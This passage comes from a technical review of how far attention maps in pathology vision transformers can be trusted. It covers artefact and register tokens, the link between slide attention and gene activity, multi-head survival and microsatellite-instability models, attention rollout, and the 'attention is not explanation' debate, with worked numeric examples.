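The remedy is to give the model extra tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any place in the image. Models trained with registers had no high-norm image tokens, and their maps looked much cleaner. On one set of photographs, an algorithm that finds objects using DINOv2's features scored 35.3 without registers and 55.4 with them.

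It is less clear which models have the problem. Among six sizes of DINOv2, Darcet and colleagues found high-norm tokens only in the three largest, but they also found them in mid-sized models trained with labels or captions. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues repeated the work in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) and found them in some small models as well. They also showed that in one DINOv2 model, a token could dominate the attention map without having an unusually high norm, so a check for artefacts has to look at both attention and norms.

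Springenberg and colleagues report neither, but putting their averages for a head into the formula above gives a value for $\sigma/\mu$, which measures how concentrated the head's attention is. The value is about 1 for ViT-T's head 3. For ViT-L, it is about 10 for head 4 and about 9 for head 15, whichever of the three masks is used. A head that put all its attention on one square of a 14-by-14 grid would score 14. The formula holds exactly only within one image, so these values are approximate, but they suggest that heads 4 and 15 put most of their attention on very few squares.

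Artefact tokens would produce this pattern, and ViT-L is a large model first trained with labels, one of the types in which Darcet and colleagues found such tokens. However, heads 4 and 15 also put more than half of their attention on nuclei, which are not plain background. Artefacts might still appear there, because they seem to depend on how similar a square is to its neighbours, and a lymph node can contain large areas of closely packed, similar cells. Head 10's attention seems to be more spread out over the background, with a value of about 3, so it may respond to empty space itself. Measuring the length of the token vectors in this model would help to decide between these explanations.

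Artefacts are a less likely explanation for the heads in HIPT that attend to white space. Chen and colleagues trained HIPT with the original DINO, and both studies of artefacts found none in DINO, though they tested it only on photographs.

### Checks in pathology models

*Masked Attention as a Mechanism for Improving Interpretability of Vision Transformers* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2024) examines attention to background in a model that grades prostate cancer. Like HIPT, the model has three transformers in sequence. The middle one compares the 64 patches within each region of 2,048 by 2,048 pixels, and some of those patches contain no tissue. In the ordinary version of the model, some empty patches had high attention.

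Grisi and colleagues then trained a version that can't attend to empty patches. It sets their raw attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights exactly zero. On the test slides, both versions scored 0.899 for agreement with the reference grades, on a scale where 1 is perfect and larger errors count more.

A model can therefore grade prostate cancer just as well without attending to empty patches. This doesn't show that the ordinary model made no use of information from those patches, because the masked model was trained without them from the start. Masking the empty patches in the ordinary model, without retraining it, would test whether it used them. Grisi and colleagues also describe the masked maps as more accurate, but the mask guarantees a dark background, so the dark background is no evidence that the rest of the map is right. They didn't measure vector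 lengths, so it is unclear whether the bright empty patches were artefacts of the kind that Darcet and colleagues describe.

*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) suggests a way to check existing pathology encoders without retraining them. The method finds the neurons that create the high-norm tokens and edits their activity. If a background head loses its bright spots after this edit, the spots were probably artefacts.

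Some newer pathology encoders have registers from the start. Atlas, an encoder with 640 million parameters, has eight, according to slides from the Mayo Foundation (2026). Registers should make its head maps cleaner, but the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that they only move the excess attention from background squares to the extra tokens.

This can make a map more misleading. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, studied four sizes of DINOv2 with registers. In the last layer, they restricted the class token's attention to either the image squares or the registers, and compared the result with the normal output. In the two smallest models, the image squares alone reproduced the output almost perfectly. In the largest, with 1.1 billion parameters, the squares alone did not, and the registers alone came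 closer. For one photograph, the part of the output that came from the image squares was almost unrelated to the whole output (a cosine similarity of −0.009, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated).

A head map from an encoder with registers could match a pathologist's outline perfectly and still leave out the source of most of the head's output, because the usual map shows only the image squares and not the registers. In the two largest models, the class token gave more attention to the registers than it did in the smaller models. Atlas is between those two in size, but whether the same happens in Atlas is an open question. Anyone who publishes head maps from an encoder with registers should report how much attention the registers received.

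### Slide attention and gene activity

Gene activity provides a more independent comparison for attention maps than masks drawn from a slide, because the masks rely on the same visible information as the model. Spatial transcriptomics measures which genes are active at thousands of known spots on a slice of tissue. Researchers can then test whether spots with high attention differ biologically from spots with low attention.

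Srikanthan, Jamzad and colleagues (2026), in *Do Foundation Models See Biology?*, made this comparison for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer. They trained slide aggregators on the outputs of six frozen patch encoders, five trained on pathology images and one on photographs, to predict five genetic changes in the tumour. The aggregators used a version of Ilse and colleagues' attention pooling, which has no separate heads, so the study tests slide maps and not head specialisation.

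They then applied the trained models to 18 tissue samples with about 69,000 measured spots. In each sample, they compared the tenth of the spots with the most attention to the tenth with the least, using 87 measures of gene activity. Some were single genes, and others combined many genes, such as all those involved in repairing DNA. They expressed each difference as Cohen's $d$:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean at high attention} - \text{mean at low attention}}{\text{standard deviation within the groups}}$$

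| Measure of gene activity | Mean $d$ | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Pathways (genes with a shared function) | 0.329 | 78% |
| Glioblastoma subtypes | 0.295 | 79% |
| Glioblastoma gene programs | 0.194 | 72% |
| Cell types | 0.068 | 37% |
| Single genes | 0.055 | 25% |

These differences are modest. If values in both groups follow a bell curve, a $d$ of 0.329 means that a random high-attention spot has more pathway activity than a random low-attention spot 59% of the time. For single genes, the figure is 52%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Comparing only the top and bottom tenths also makes the difference look larger than it is over the whole tissue.

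Among the pathways, DNA repair had the highest value (0.408), followed closely by energy production and cell division. The value was 0.224 for markers of tumour cells and 0.002 for markers of T cells, a kind of immune cell. The models therefore attended somewhat more to areas of active tumour, but no more to areas with T cells. This makes sense because they were predicting changes in the tumour's own genes.

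Srikanthan and colleagues take the contrast between pathways and single genes as evidence that attention follows broad programs of gene activity rather than individual genes. That may be true, but averaging could produce the same contrast. Measurements of a single gene are noisy, and much of the noise cancels out when a score combines many genes. If $n$ genes each have a difference of $d_1$, and any two of them have a correlation of $\rho$ within the groups, their average has

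$$d_n = \frac{d_1}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1 + (n-1)\rho}{n}}}$$

With $d_1 = 0.055$, $\rho = 0.02$ and 200 genes, $d_n$ is about 0.35. A pathway could therefore reach the reported level even if attention were no more closely related to the pathway than to its individual genes. Scores from random gene sets of the same size would show how much of the gap comes from averaging.

The significance figures need caution for a similar reason to the PCam p-values. Neighbouring spots tend to be similar in both attention and gene activity, but a standard t-test treats them as independent. A stricter baseline would be the same attention map shifted to another position on the tissue, which keeps the map's smoothness but breaks any real match with gene activity.

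An attention map can also look neat but have only a weak connection to gene activity. Srikanthan and colleagues used Moran's I to measure how similar attention was at neighbouring spots. It is near 1 for large uniform areas and near 0 for a random scatter. The encoder trained on photographs had the smoothest maps, with a Moran's I of 0.595 against an average of 0.464 for the pathology encoders. But its maps had the weakest connection to gene activity, with an average $d$ for pathways of 0.161 against 0.363 for the others.

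The encoders also differed on particular tissues. With GigaPath, attention was higher where genes typical of nerve cells were active ($d = 0.355$), but with H-Optimus-1 it was lower ($d = -0.200$). Overall, differences between the tissue samples mattered much more than the choice of encoder or the genetic change the model had to predict.

The small effect of the prediction task makes the maps less convincing as explanations. On one of the five tasks, detecting extra copies of the gene PDGFRA, models trained on that task alone did little better than chance, with a best cross-validation AUC of 0.548. If their attention matched the pathways about as well as that of the successful models, we would learn little from the match about how models make correct predictions. Srikanthan and colleagues caution that attention and gene activity may be related only because both depend on how the tissue looks.

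### How attention moves when an aggregator is trained

A map from a trained aggregator reflects both what the aggregator learned from the task and the attention patterns it had before. Comparing maps from before and after task training is one way to separate the two. *Masked pre-training of transformers for histology image analysis* describes an early version of this comparison with MaskHIT, a slide transformer that is pre-trained without labels and then trained on a particular task. On a lung slide that was entirely tumour, the model gave more attention to areas of dead tissue, which a map of "tumour" could not have distinguished. But the method averages attention over all heads, so it can't show whether individual heads changed, and the published figure has only one slide for each of four cancers.

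In the preprint *Harness Behavioural Analysis for Unpacking the Bio-Interpretability of Pathology Foundation Models*, Hu, Batchkala and colleagues (2026) made the comparison more systematic. They recorded which tissue gained attention (influx) and which lost it (efflux) when they fine-tuned a slide aggregator. They used two frozen pathology encoders, UNI and prov-GigaPath, and five tasks, including finding tumour in lymph nodes and predicting how ovarian cancer responds to a drug.

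With both encoders, most of the tissue lost attention and a few small areas gained a lot. Some of this is arithmetic, because when a few patches gain attention, the others must lose it. More importantly, the areas that gained attention hardly overlapped between the two encoders, although the models were about equally accurate. Hu and colleagues conclude that a map depends mainly on the encoder's features, and much less on accuracy or fine-tuning.

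Attributing the disagreement to the encoders also requires knowing how much two aggregators disagree when they use the same encoder but start from different random values. If they disagree nearly as much, chance in training would be a better explanation than the encoder.

Even a convincing attention map can prove only a limited amount about the disease. If UNI's map for a slide highlights a plausible kind of tissue, a pathologist cannot conclude from that map alone that a model needs this tissue for the prediction, because prov-GigaPath does about as well with its attention mostly elsewhere. Several tissues may carry the same information, or one or both models may rely on tissue that their maps do not highlight.

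## Survival and biomarker models: what separate heads contribute

Slide aggregators can have several heads too, each with its own weights over the patches of a slide. In a small aggregator, a head's output feeds almost directly into the prediction, so researchers can measure what the head contributes as well as map where it attends. The clearest example is a survival model from 2021.

### Eight heads that predict survival

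In *MHAttnSurv*, Jiang, Suriawinata and Hassanpour (2021) trained slide aggregators to predict how long cancer patients would live. They used 6,162 slides from 2,375 patients in The Cancer Genome Atlas and studied four cancers separately: bladder, breast, colon and lower-grade glioma (a group of slower-growing brain tumours).

A convolutional network trained on photographs first turns each patch into a vector of 512 numbers. Each of the eight heads then compares a learned query, which is the same for every slide, with a key computed from the patch's whole vector, and softmax turns the results into weights. However, each head passes on only part of the vector. Head 1 averages the first 64 numbers of each patch, head 2 the next 64, and so on. The model joins the eight averages end to end, and a single linear layer turns them into a risk score. As in CLAM, the score is, apart from a constant,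 a sum over patches, here with a separate sum for each head:

$$r = \sum_{h=1}^{8} \sum_{k} a_k^{(h)} \left(w^{(h)} \cdot x_k^{(h)}\right)$$

Here $a_k^{(h)}$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to patch $k$, $x_k^{(h)}$ is the head's part of the patch vector, and $w^{(h)}$ holds the linear layer's weights for that part. The term in brackets is patch $k$'s risk score in head $h$, which can be negative.

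Jiang and colleagues measured accuracy with the concordance index, or c-index. This is the fraction of patient pairs in which the patient who died first had the higher risk score. A perfect model scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. Only pairs in which we know who died first are counted, and some are excluded because many patients were still alive at their last visit. Suppose Anna died after one year, Ben left the study alive after two, and Clara died after three. Both of Anna's pairs count because she died first in each, but the pair of Ben and Clara is excluded because nobody knows which of them died first.

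The eight-head model had an average c-index of 0.640 over the four cancers, against 0.603 for plain averaging of the patches.

### Keeping one head at a time

Jiang and colleagues tested what each head contributed by setting the output of the other seven to zero and calculating the c-index from that head alone.

| Cancer | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Head 4 | Head 5 | Head 6 | Head 7 | Head 8 | All eight |
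|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bladder | **0.551** | 0.548 | 0.511 | 0.510 | 0.521 | 0.495 | 0.507 | 0.542 | 0.604 |
| Breast | 0.511 | 0.561 | 0.545 | **0.601** | 0.580 | 0.507 | 0.571 | 0.560 | 0.607 |
| Colon | 0.512 | 0.503 | **0.615** | 0.545 | 0.573 | 0.554 | 0.590 | 0.533 | 0.636 |
| Glioma | 0.585 | **0.690** | 0.630 | 0.650 | 0.582 | 0.663 | 0.544 | 0.574 | 0.714 |

A different head (in bold) did best on its own for each cancer, and all eight together always did better than any single head. In breast cancer the margin was only 0.006, which is too small to mean much with 144 deaths in the data.

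Jiang and colleagues conclude that the heads provide complementary information. They probably do, but they could do so without attending to different tissue. Each head has access to only 64 of the 512 features, so the full model would probably outperform a single head even if all eight attention maps were identical. To test whether differences in attention also contribute, one could give every head the same attention weights while letting each keep its own features.

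The test measures whether a head is sufficient, meaning how well the model ranks patients with that head alone. It doesn't measure whether the head is necessary, meaning whether the full model would do worse without it. A made-up example with two heads and four patients, listed in the order in which they died, shows how far apart these can be:

| | First to die | Second | Third | Fourth | C-index |
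|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 4 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Head B | 0 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Sum | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1.00 |

Head B alone is no better than chance (ties count as half), but it corrects an error in head A, which overrates the second and third patients, perhaps because their slides have a darker stain. Without head B, the c-index would fall from 1.00 to 0.67. Conversely, if two heads carry the same information, each does well alone, but removing either one would do the model little harm. So head 2's score of 0.503 in colon cancer doesn't show that the model could do without it. Testing that requires removing head 2 and keeping the other seven.

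### Where the heads attend and what they deliver

For a glioma slide, Jiang and colleagues also drew a map for each head. On their scale, 1 means an equal share of the attention and 2 means twice that. Head 5 attended mainly to areas with densely packed nuclei and new blood vessels, and head 7 attended to similar areas more strongly. Head 1 attended mostly to what was probably normal tissue, and head 8 to the edges of the tissue.

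Head 7, which attended to the tumour, had the lowest c-index of the eight heads for glioma (0.544). The head that attended to tissue edges scored 0.574, and head 1, which attended to normal tissue, scored 0.585. This suggests that attention to the tumour does not by itself make a head useful. Jiang and colleagues suggest that head 1 can help because normal tissue on a slide may be a sign of better survival. However, the maps come from one slide and the c-indices come from many patients and several rounds of training, and a head may not attend to the same tissue across patients or rounds.

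They then compared the heads' attention weights and risk scores over glioma patches. Attention weights were weakly correlated between heads, with values from −0.13 to 0.41, but risk scores were often much more strongly correlated. For heads 2 and 5, the correlation was 0.12 for attention and 0.66 for risk scores. Heads with very different attention maps can therefore mostly agree on which patches indicate a high risk.

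However, many of the strong correlations were negative. Heads 1 and 2 had a correlation of −0.88, so patches that raise the risk in one head tend to lower it in the other. This may be because the main difference between patches, such as how many nuclei they contain, affects most of the 512 features. Almost any score calculated from 64 of them would then correlate with that difference, either positively or negatively. If so, risk scores with random weights in place of the learned ones should also correlate strongly, with mixed signs.

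The patch risk scores from heads 2 and 7 were well correlated (0.67), but the heads' c-indices were far apart, at 0.690 and 0.544. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that the attention pattern drives a head's performance. The argument is weak, because a correlation of 0.67 leaves more than half of the variance in one head's scores unexplained by the other's, and this unexplained variance could account for the difference in performance. A direct test would be to combine head 7's risk scores with head 2's attention weights and check whether the c-index rises above 0.544.

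### Did several heads help at all?

Jiang and colleagues also trained versions with other numbers of heads. One head gave an average c-index of 0.609, four gave 0.630, eight 0.640, sixteen 0.629 and thirty-two 0.623. This comparison is a fairer test of separate attention, since the one-head version uses all 512 features. But they chose eight heads because of these same scores, so the score for eight is probably slightly too high.

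Three years later, the same three researchers and a new colleague tested the design again as a baseline for MaskHIT. In *Masked pre-training of transformers for histology image analysis*, they repeated the cross-validation five times on five cancers, three of which were in the first study. The multi-head model averaged 0.594, single-head attention pooling 0.590 and plain averaging 0.588. These scores are practically the same, given standard deviations of 0.004 to 0.008 between repeats. Several heads helped somewhat more in classifying cancers. For example, the AUC for telling two kinds of brain tumour apart was 0.946, against 0.925.

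*Revisiting End-to-End Learning with Slide-level Supervision in Computational Pathology* (2025) gives a mathematical argument for using several heads. It introduces ABMILX, a multi-head version of attention pooling, and argues that extra heads bring no benefit if the attention of all heads is perfectly correlated, but lower the optimisation risk if the heads specialise. The proof assumes that heads specialise, so it isn't evidence that they do. Weakly correlated attention also doesn't guarantee a noticeable gain in practice. MHAttnSurv's heads had weakly correlated attention for glioma, where the second study found a c-index of 0.657 with several heads and 0.655 with one.

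### Sixteen heads for microsatellite instability

The second case is much larger. In *Transformer-based biomarker prediction from colorectal cancer histology*, Wagner, Reisenbüchler and colleagues (2023) collected ordinary H&E slides from more than 13,000 patients, in 16 groups from several countries, to predict microsatellite instability (MSI). Microsatellites are short, repeated stretches of DNA that change in length when a cell can no longer repair certain copying errors. About 13% of the bowel cancers in the collection had MSI. Doctors test for it because tumours with MSI often respond to immunotherapy.

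A frozen patch encoder turns each 256-micrometre-wide patch into a vector. A transformer with two layers of eight heads then combines the vectors and makes the prediction from its class token. Wagner and colleagues trained it on surgical samples from every group except one from Yorkshire, then tested it on that group. It detected 99% of the tumours with MSI, and more than 99% of its negative predictions were correct. The AUC was 0.97 on these surgical samples. On small biopsies, which are harder to classify, it was 0.92 in Yorkshire and 0.86 in Mainz.

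Little of this accuracy depends on having several heads. When Wagner and colleagues trained on four of the groups together, single-head attention pooling with the same encoder reached 0.96 and the transformer reached 0.97. The difference was larger with fewer patients, as the transformer reached 0.92 with 250 patients while attention pooling needed 4,000 to pass 0.90. That advantage may come from other parts of the transformer, such as its comparisons between patches.

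Wagner and colleagues published maps for eight of the 16 heads, four from each layer. Some heads in the last layer highlighted features that pathologists associate with MSI, such as solid growth and immune cells inside the tumour. Others highlighted healthy muscle and blood vessels. There is no c-index or AUC for single heads, so it's unclear whether the heads that highlighted muscle matter to the prediction. The maps also show the top 5% of patches in a single colour, which hides differences among 600 patches on a slide with 12,000.

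Maps from the two layers also mean different things. In the first layer, the class token has received no information from the slide, so its query is the same for every patient, as in MHAttnSurv. By the second layer, both the query and the patch tokens contain information from the whole slide, so a second-layer weight on a muscle patch may bring in information that came from elsewhere on the slide.

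### Attention rollout

Attention rollout tries to account for this mixing. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed it for language models, and Wagner and colleagues used it for their main attention map. For each layer $l$, rollout averages the attention matrices of all heads into $\bar{A}^{(l)}$. It then mixes this average equally with the identity matrix $I$, which stands for the path on which a token bypasses the heads unchanged. Finally, it multiplies the layers together:

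$$\hat{A}^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bar{A}^{(l)} + \tfrac{1}{2} I, \qquad R = \hat{A}^{(L)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(2)} \hat{A}^{(1)}$$

The attention map is the class token's row of $R$. A small example has two layers and three tokens: the class token, a tumour patch and a stroma patch. The numbers in brackets are the weights on these tokens, in that order.

| Layer and token | Average attention | After mixing with $I$ |
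|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, class token | (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) |
| Layer 1, tumour patch | (0, 0.8, 0.2) | (0, 0.9, 0.1) |
| Layer 1, stroma patch | (0, 0.8, 0.2) | (0, 0.4, 0.6) |
| Layer 2, class token | (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) |

The class token's row of $R$ is

$$0.6\,(0.6, 0.3, 0.1) + 0.1\,(0, 0.9, 0.1) + 0.3\,(0, 0.4, 0.6) = (0.36, 0.39, 0.25)$$

In the last layer alone, the stroma patch has three times the weight of the tumour patch. Rollout gives the tumour patch more weight than the stroma patch because the class token attended to the tumour in the first layer, and the stroma token had picked up information from the tumour before the class token attended to the stroma token.

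Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small language model that predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural. They blanked out one word at a time and measured how much the probability of the right answer changed. The rank correlation with these changes was 0.71 for rollout and 0.29 for ordinary attention in the last layer. Ordinary attention in the first layer reached 0.69, so rollout barely improved on a much simpler map. For a sentence sentiment classifier, they compared both methods with gradients instead, and the correlation was close to zero for last-layer attention (0.09) and rollout (0.13).

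Rollout can't show what separate heads contribute, because it starts by averaging them. If one head attends only to tumour and another only to stroma, their average is the same as for two heads that each divide their attention evenly between the two. *GMAR* (2025) weights the heads by gradients instead of averaging them equally, but it still produces a single map. Recent pathology papers also show combined maps. For example, *Deep Learning From Routine Histology Improves Risk Stratification for Biochemical Recurrence* (2026), on prostate cancer, multiplies attention across layers and describes the result as a "first approximation" of interpretability.

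Rollout also leaves out most of the network: the values, the output projection, normalisation and the feed-forward networks. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), who list these omissions in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, therefore reject rollout as a faithful explanation of the model and use it only to study how attention combines across layers. In their models, which estimate a person's age from metabolic measurements, the rows of $R$ became more alike with depth. When the rows are nearly identical, the class token's map is nearly the same as any other token's, so it shows little about what information the class token in particular has gathered.

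This should be a smaller problem for Wagner and colleagues' two-layer model. Mixing with $I$ keeps at least half of each token's weight on itself in each layer, so at least a quarter remains after two layers. The rows therefore can't become identical on a slide with thousands of patches. In a 12-layer aggregator such as MaskHIT, the guaranteed share would be only 1 in 4,096.

### How much weight, and in which direction

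Every number in a rollout map is zero or positive, so the map can't show whether a patch is evidence for or against MSI. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) argues that rollout is closer than gradient-based maps to how the transformer actually routes information, but acknowledges that it doesn't depend on which class the model predicts.

Wagner and colleagues therefore made a second map. They ran each patch on its own through the aggregator, as if it were the whole slide, and coloured it by the resulting MSI score, which runs from 0 to 1 and needs no rescaling. The rollout map estimates how much weight a patch gets, and this class-score map adds an estimate of whether the patch counts for or against MSI.

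The rollout and class-score maps can look very different on the same slide. On a slide with MSI, an area of mucus-filled tumour, a known sign of MSI, was bright on both maps. On two slides without MSI, the tumour was bright on the rollout map, but all patches had low class scores. The model gave the tumour a lot of weight and correctly classified it as not having MSI. The rollout maps alone did not show which of the three tumours had MSI.

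The class-score map is also limited because it scores each patch as a one-patch slide. The aggregator was trained on whole slides with up to 12,000 patches, so a single patch is far outside its training data. Scoring patches alone also can't show effects that depend on their neighbours. In MHAttnSurv, a patch's weight times its risk score is exactly what the patch adds to a head's output, but multiplying the two maps from Wagner and colleagues does not give a patch's contribution.

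Two pathologists then examined 160 patches from 40 patients. Each was among the 100 patches with the most attention on its slide, and half had high class scores and half had low ones. Tumour appeared in 99% of the high-scoring patches and 81% of the low-scoring ones, mucus-filled areas in 40% and 10%, and immune cells in 28% and 20%. (The paper prints these figures in the form "0.99%", but they must be proportions.) The mucus result is good evidence that the class scores reflect a real sign of MSI.

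The study provides less evidence about attention, because the pathologists saw no low-attention patches. Many surgical slides are mostly tumour, so most randomly chosen patches might also have contained it. Wagner and colleagues also found high attention on relevant tissue in two slides with MSI that the model had missed.

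## The dispute over whether attention weights explain a prediction

A pathologist can tell whether a model's most heavily weighted patches look relevant, but not whether the weights explain its prediction. Language-model researchers have argued about this since 2019, when two papers tested attention weights as explanations and a third replied. Their models processed words instead of patches, but many used nearly the same attention pooling as Ilse and colleagues, so much of the argument also applies to slide aggregators.

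### Different weights, same output

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and changing the weights should change the prediction. They tested this on tasks such as judging film reviews, classifying hospital discharge summaries and answering questions about news articles. Their main model was a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions before attention combines the words, so the vector for each word also contains information about the words around it.

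They compared attention with two other measures, the gradient and leave-one-out. The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word when the attention weights stay fixed. Leave-one-out measures how much the output changes when the word is removed. They compared the rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of words in the same order and 0 if they agree on half of the pairs.

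| Task | Attention and gradient, recurrent model | Attention and leave-one-out, recurrent model | Attention and gradient, model without mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (negative) | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Newsgroup posts (baseball) | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Discharge summaries (acute anaemia) | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Questions about news | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

In the recurrent model, the agreement was weak. A $\tau$ of 0.37 means attention and the gradient put a random pair of words in the same order about 69% of the time, and a $\tau$ of 0.08 means 54%. The gradient and leave-one-out agreed considerably better than either did with attention.

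The last column is more relevant to pathology because in these simpler models each word's vector depends only on that word, just as each patch vector from a frozen encoder depends only on its patch. Attention agreed much better with the gradient in these models. This is partly because, with fixed weights, a word's gradient in such a model is its attention weight multiplied by other factors. But agreement with leave-one-out was also higher than in the recurrent model, by about 0.375 on average. The criticism therefore seems to apply more to TransMIL, whose layers mix the patches, than to attention pooling.

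For the second test, Jain and Wallace changed the weights of trained models and left everything else alone. Shuffling the weights at random often made little difference. In one negative film review, the median change in the output was 0.006. They then searched for the most different weights that would leave the output almost unchanged:

$$\max_{\tilde\alpha}\ \text{JSD}(\tilde\alpha, \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{TVD}\big(\hat y(\tilde\alpha), \hat y(\alpha)\big) \le \epsilon$$

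Here $\alpha$ holds the original weights and $\tilde\alpha$ the new ones. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much two sets of weights differ, and the total variation distance (TVD) is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of output probabilities. In the film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the new ones highlighted "was", but the model gave a 0.01 probability of a positive review with both sets of weights. Jain and Wallace argue that the two words can't both be responsible for the prediction, so highlighting either one is misleading.

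For a slide, we can prove that such alternatives exist without searching for them. Suppose a slide has 8,800 patches, each represented by a vector of 1,024 numbers. By Carathéodory's theorem, any weighted average of these vectors is also a weighted average of at most 1,025 of them. We could therefore set the weights of at least 7,775 patches to zero, adjust the others, and get exactly the same slide vector and prediction.

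### Erasing weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set an easier test. They asked only whether the weights in the last attention layer correctly rank the vectors entering that layer by importance, leaving aside all earlier processing. They used models that sort questions by topic or predict a review's rating. In each trained model, they set some of the weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and ran the classifier on the new average. Without rescaling, the average would shrink towards zero, outside the range the classifier was trained on.

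They first removed one vector at a time, either the one with the highest weight or another chosen at random. Removing the top vector usually changed the output more. But even when the two weights differed by as much as 0.4, the effects were often almost the same. For the main type of model, neither removal changed the decision in 84% to 90% of the texts, depending on the dataset. In another 8% to 12%, only removing the top vector changed it.

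This model typically weighted ten sentences or fewer, so it is surprising that the top sentence mattered so rarely. Serrano and Smith suggest that texts often repeat the relevant information. If several sentences in a question are about sport, any one of them may be enough to classify the question. A slide with a large tumour has the same problem, because the patches around the highest-weighted one often show much the same tissue.

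Serrano and Smith therefore also removed vectors cumulatively, starting from the top of a ranking, until the decision changed. A better ranking should require fewer removals. Ranking by attention usually beat a random order, but ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight often did much better. In 10 of the 16 models that mixed words before attention, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than attention for more than half of the texts. Ranking by the gradient multiplied by the weight often did slightly better still. They conclude that attention "noisily predicts" importance but is "by no means a fail-safe indicator".

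### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected mainly to how Jain and Wallace produced their alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had disconnected the weights from the part of the model that computes them and changed each one freely, separately for every text. A trained model can't do that, because it computes the weights from the word vectors with parameters that are the same for every text. The search therefore shows how the classifier would respond to weights that the model might never produce. The same objection applies to the 1,025 patches, since an attention network would have to ignore nearly all the other patches, and softmax can't give any patch a weight of exactly zero.

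Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained a complete second model to match the original's predictions with attention that was as different as possible. In outline, the second model minimises

$$L = \text{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, D(\alpha_a, \alpha_b)$$

where $b$ is the original model, $a$ is the new one, $D$ measures the difference between their attention weights, and $\lambda$ sets how much that difference counts. They also asked how much attention varies between ordinary training runs from different random starts. Alternative weights are less remarkable if they differ from the original no more than the weights from another run would.

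Even under this stricter test, different attention can accompany similar predictions, according to *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022). In their reply, Wiegreffe and Pinter thus concede that alternatives exist, but argue that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only possible one. The double negative in their title is deliberate, because they reject the claim that attention can never explain a prediction but don't claim that it always does.

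How convincing this is depends on what an attention map is supposed to explain. Whether another model could reach the same output with different attention weights matters little for explaining how one particular model reached it, but matters a great deal for learning which tissue carries information about a disease. Hu and colleagues, for example, found two accurate slide models with attention on mostly different areas.

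Later work suggests that how hard it is to find alternative attention weights depends on the task and the training. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations* reports that Wiegreffe and Pinter's method produced different attention for classification, but not for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) also trained the model to fill in hidden words. Apart from one outlier, the new model's predictions then had to move further from the original model's to achieve different attention.

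Researchers still cite both sides of the dispute. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), which predicts the laws that apply to a court case, repeats the argument that an explanation needn't be the only possible one, but it also removes the sentences with the most attention to check whether the predictions change. The review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) likewise recommends using attention maps to form hypotheses and interventions to test them.

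### A slide with three patches

Even in the simplest slide model, a patch's attention weight can differ from its effect on the prediction. Suppose a model uses attention pooling and a linear classifier with no constant term, and a slide has one patch of tumour, one of stroma and one of lymphocytes (a type of immune cell). The classifier gives each patch a score, and the slide's total is the average of these scores, weighted by attention. The model predicts cancer if the total is above zero.

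| Patch | Weight | Score | Contribution (weight × score) | Total without the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour | 0.2 | +5 | +1.00 | −0.41 |
| Stroma | 0.7 | +0.1 | +0.07 | 2.00 |
| Lymphocytes | 0.1 | −4 | −0.40 | 1.19 |

With all three patches, the total is $1.00 + 0.07 - 0.40 = 0.67$. An attention map would show the stroma as by far the most important patch, but the stroma adds only 0.07 to the total. Most of the evidence for cancer comes from the tumour, which gets a fifth of the weight. The lymphocytes count against cancer, which the map can't show.

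Deleting a patch measures something else again, because the remaining weights have to grow until they sum to 1. Without the stroma, for example, the tumour's weight rises from 0.2 to 0.67 and that of the lymphocytes from 0.1 to 0.33, so the total is $0.67 \times 5 - 0.33 \times 4 = 2.00$ (before rounding). In general, if patch $j$ has weight $a_j$ and score $s_j$, and the total is $S$, deleting it changes the total by

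$$\Delta_j = \frac{a_j\,(S - s_j)}{1 - a_j}$$

Deleting a patch raises the total if the patch's score is below the slide's average and lowers it if the score is above. The stroma's score is positive but below the average of 0.67, so the stroma contributes to the total, yet deleting it raises the total. Deleting the stroma changes the total more than deleting either of the other patches, but only deleting the tumour reverses the prediction.

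A patch's weight measures how much of the average it makes up, its contribution measures how much it adds to the total, and its deletion effect shows what the model would predict if the patch were missing. None of these is the patch's "true" importance. But a caption saying that the red areas drove the prediction is a claim about contribution or deletion, which the attention map does not show.

The example also helps to explain why Serrano and Smith's gradient rankings beat attention. In this model, the gradient of the total with respect to a patch's weight is the patch's score, and multiplying it by the weight gives the patch's contribution. Both rankings therefore use the patch scores, which attention weights don't include. A different set of weights, 0.519 for the tumour, 0 for the stroma and 0.481 for the lymphocytes, also gives a total of 0.67, although the original map was mostly stroma.

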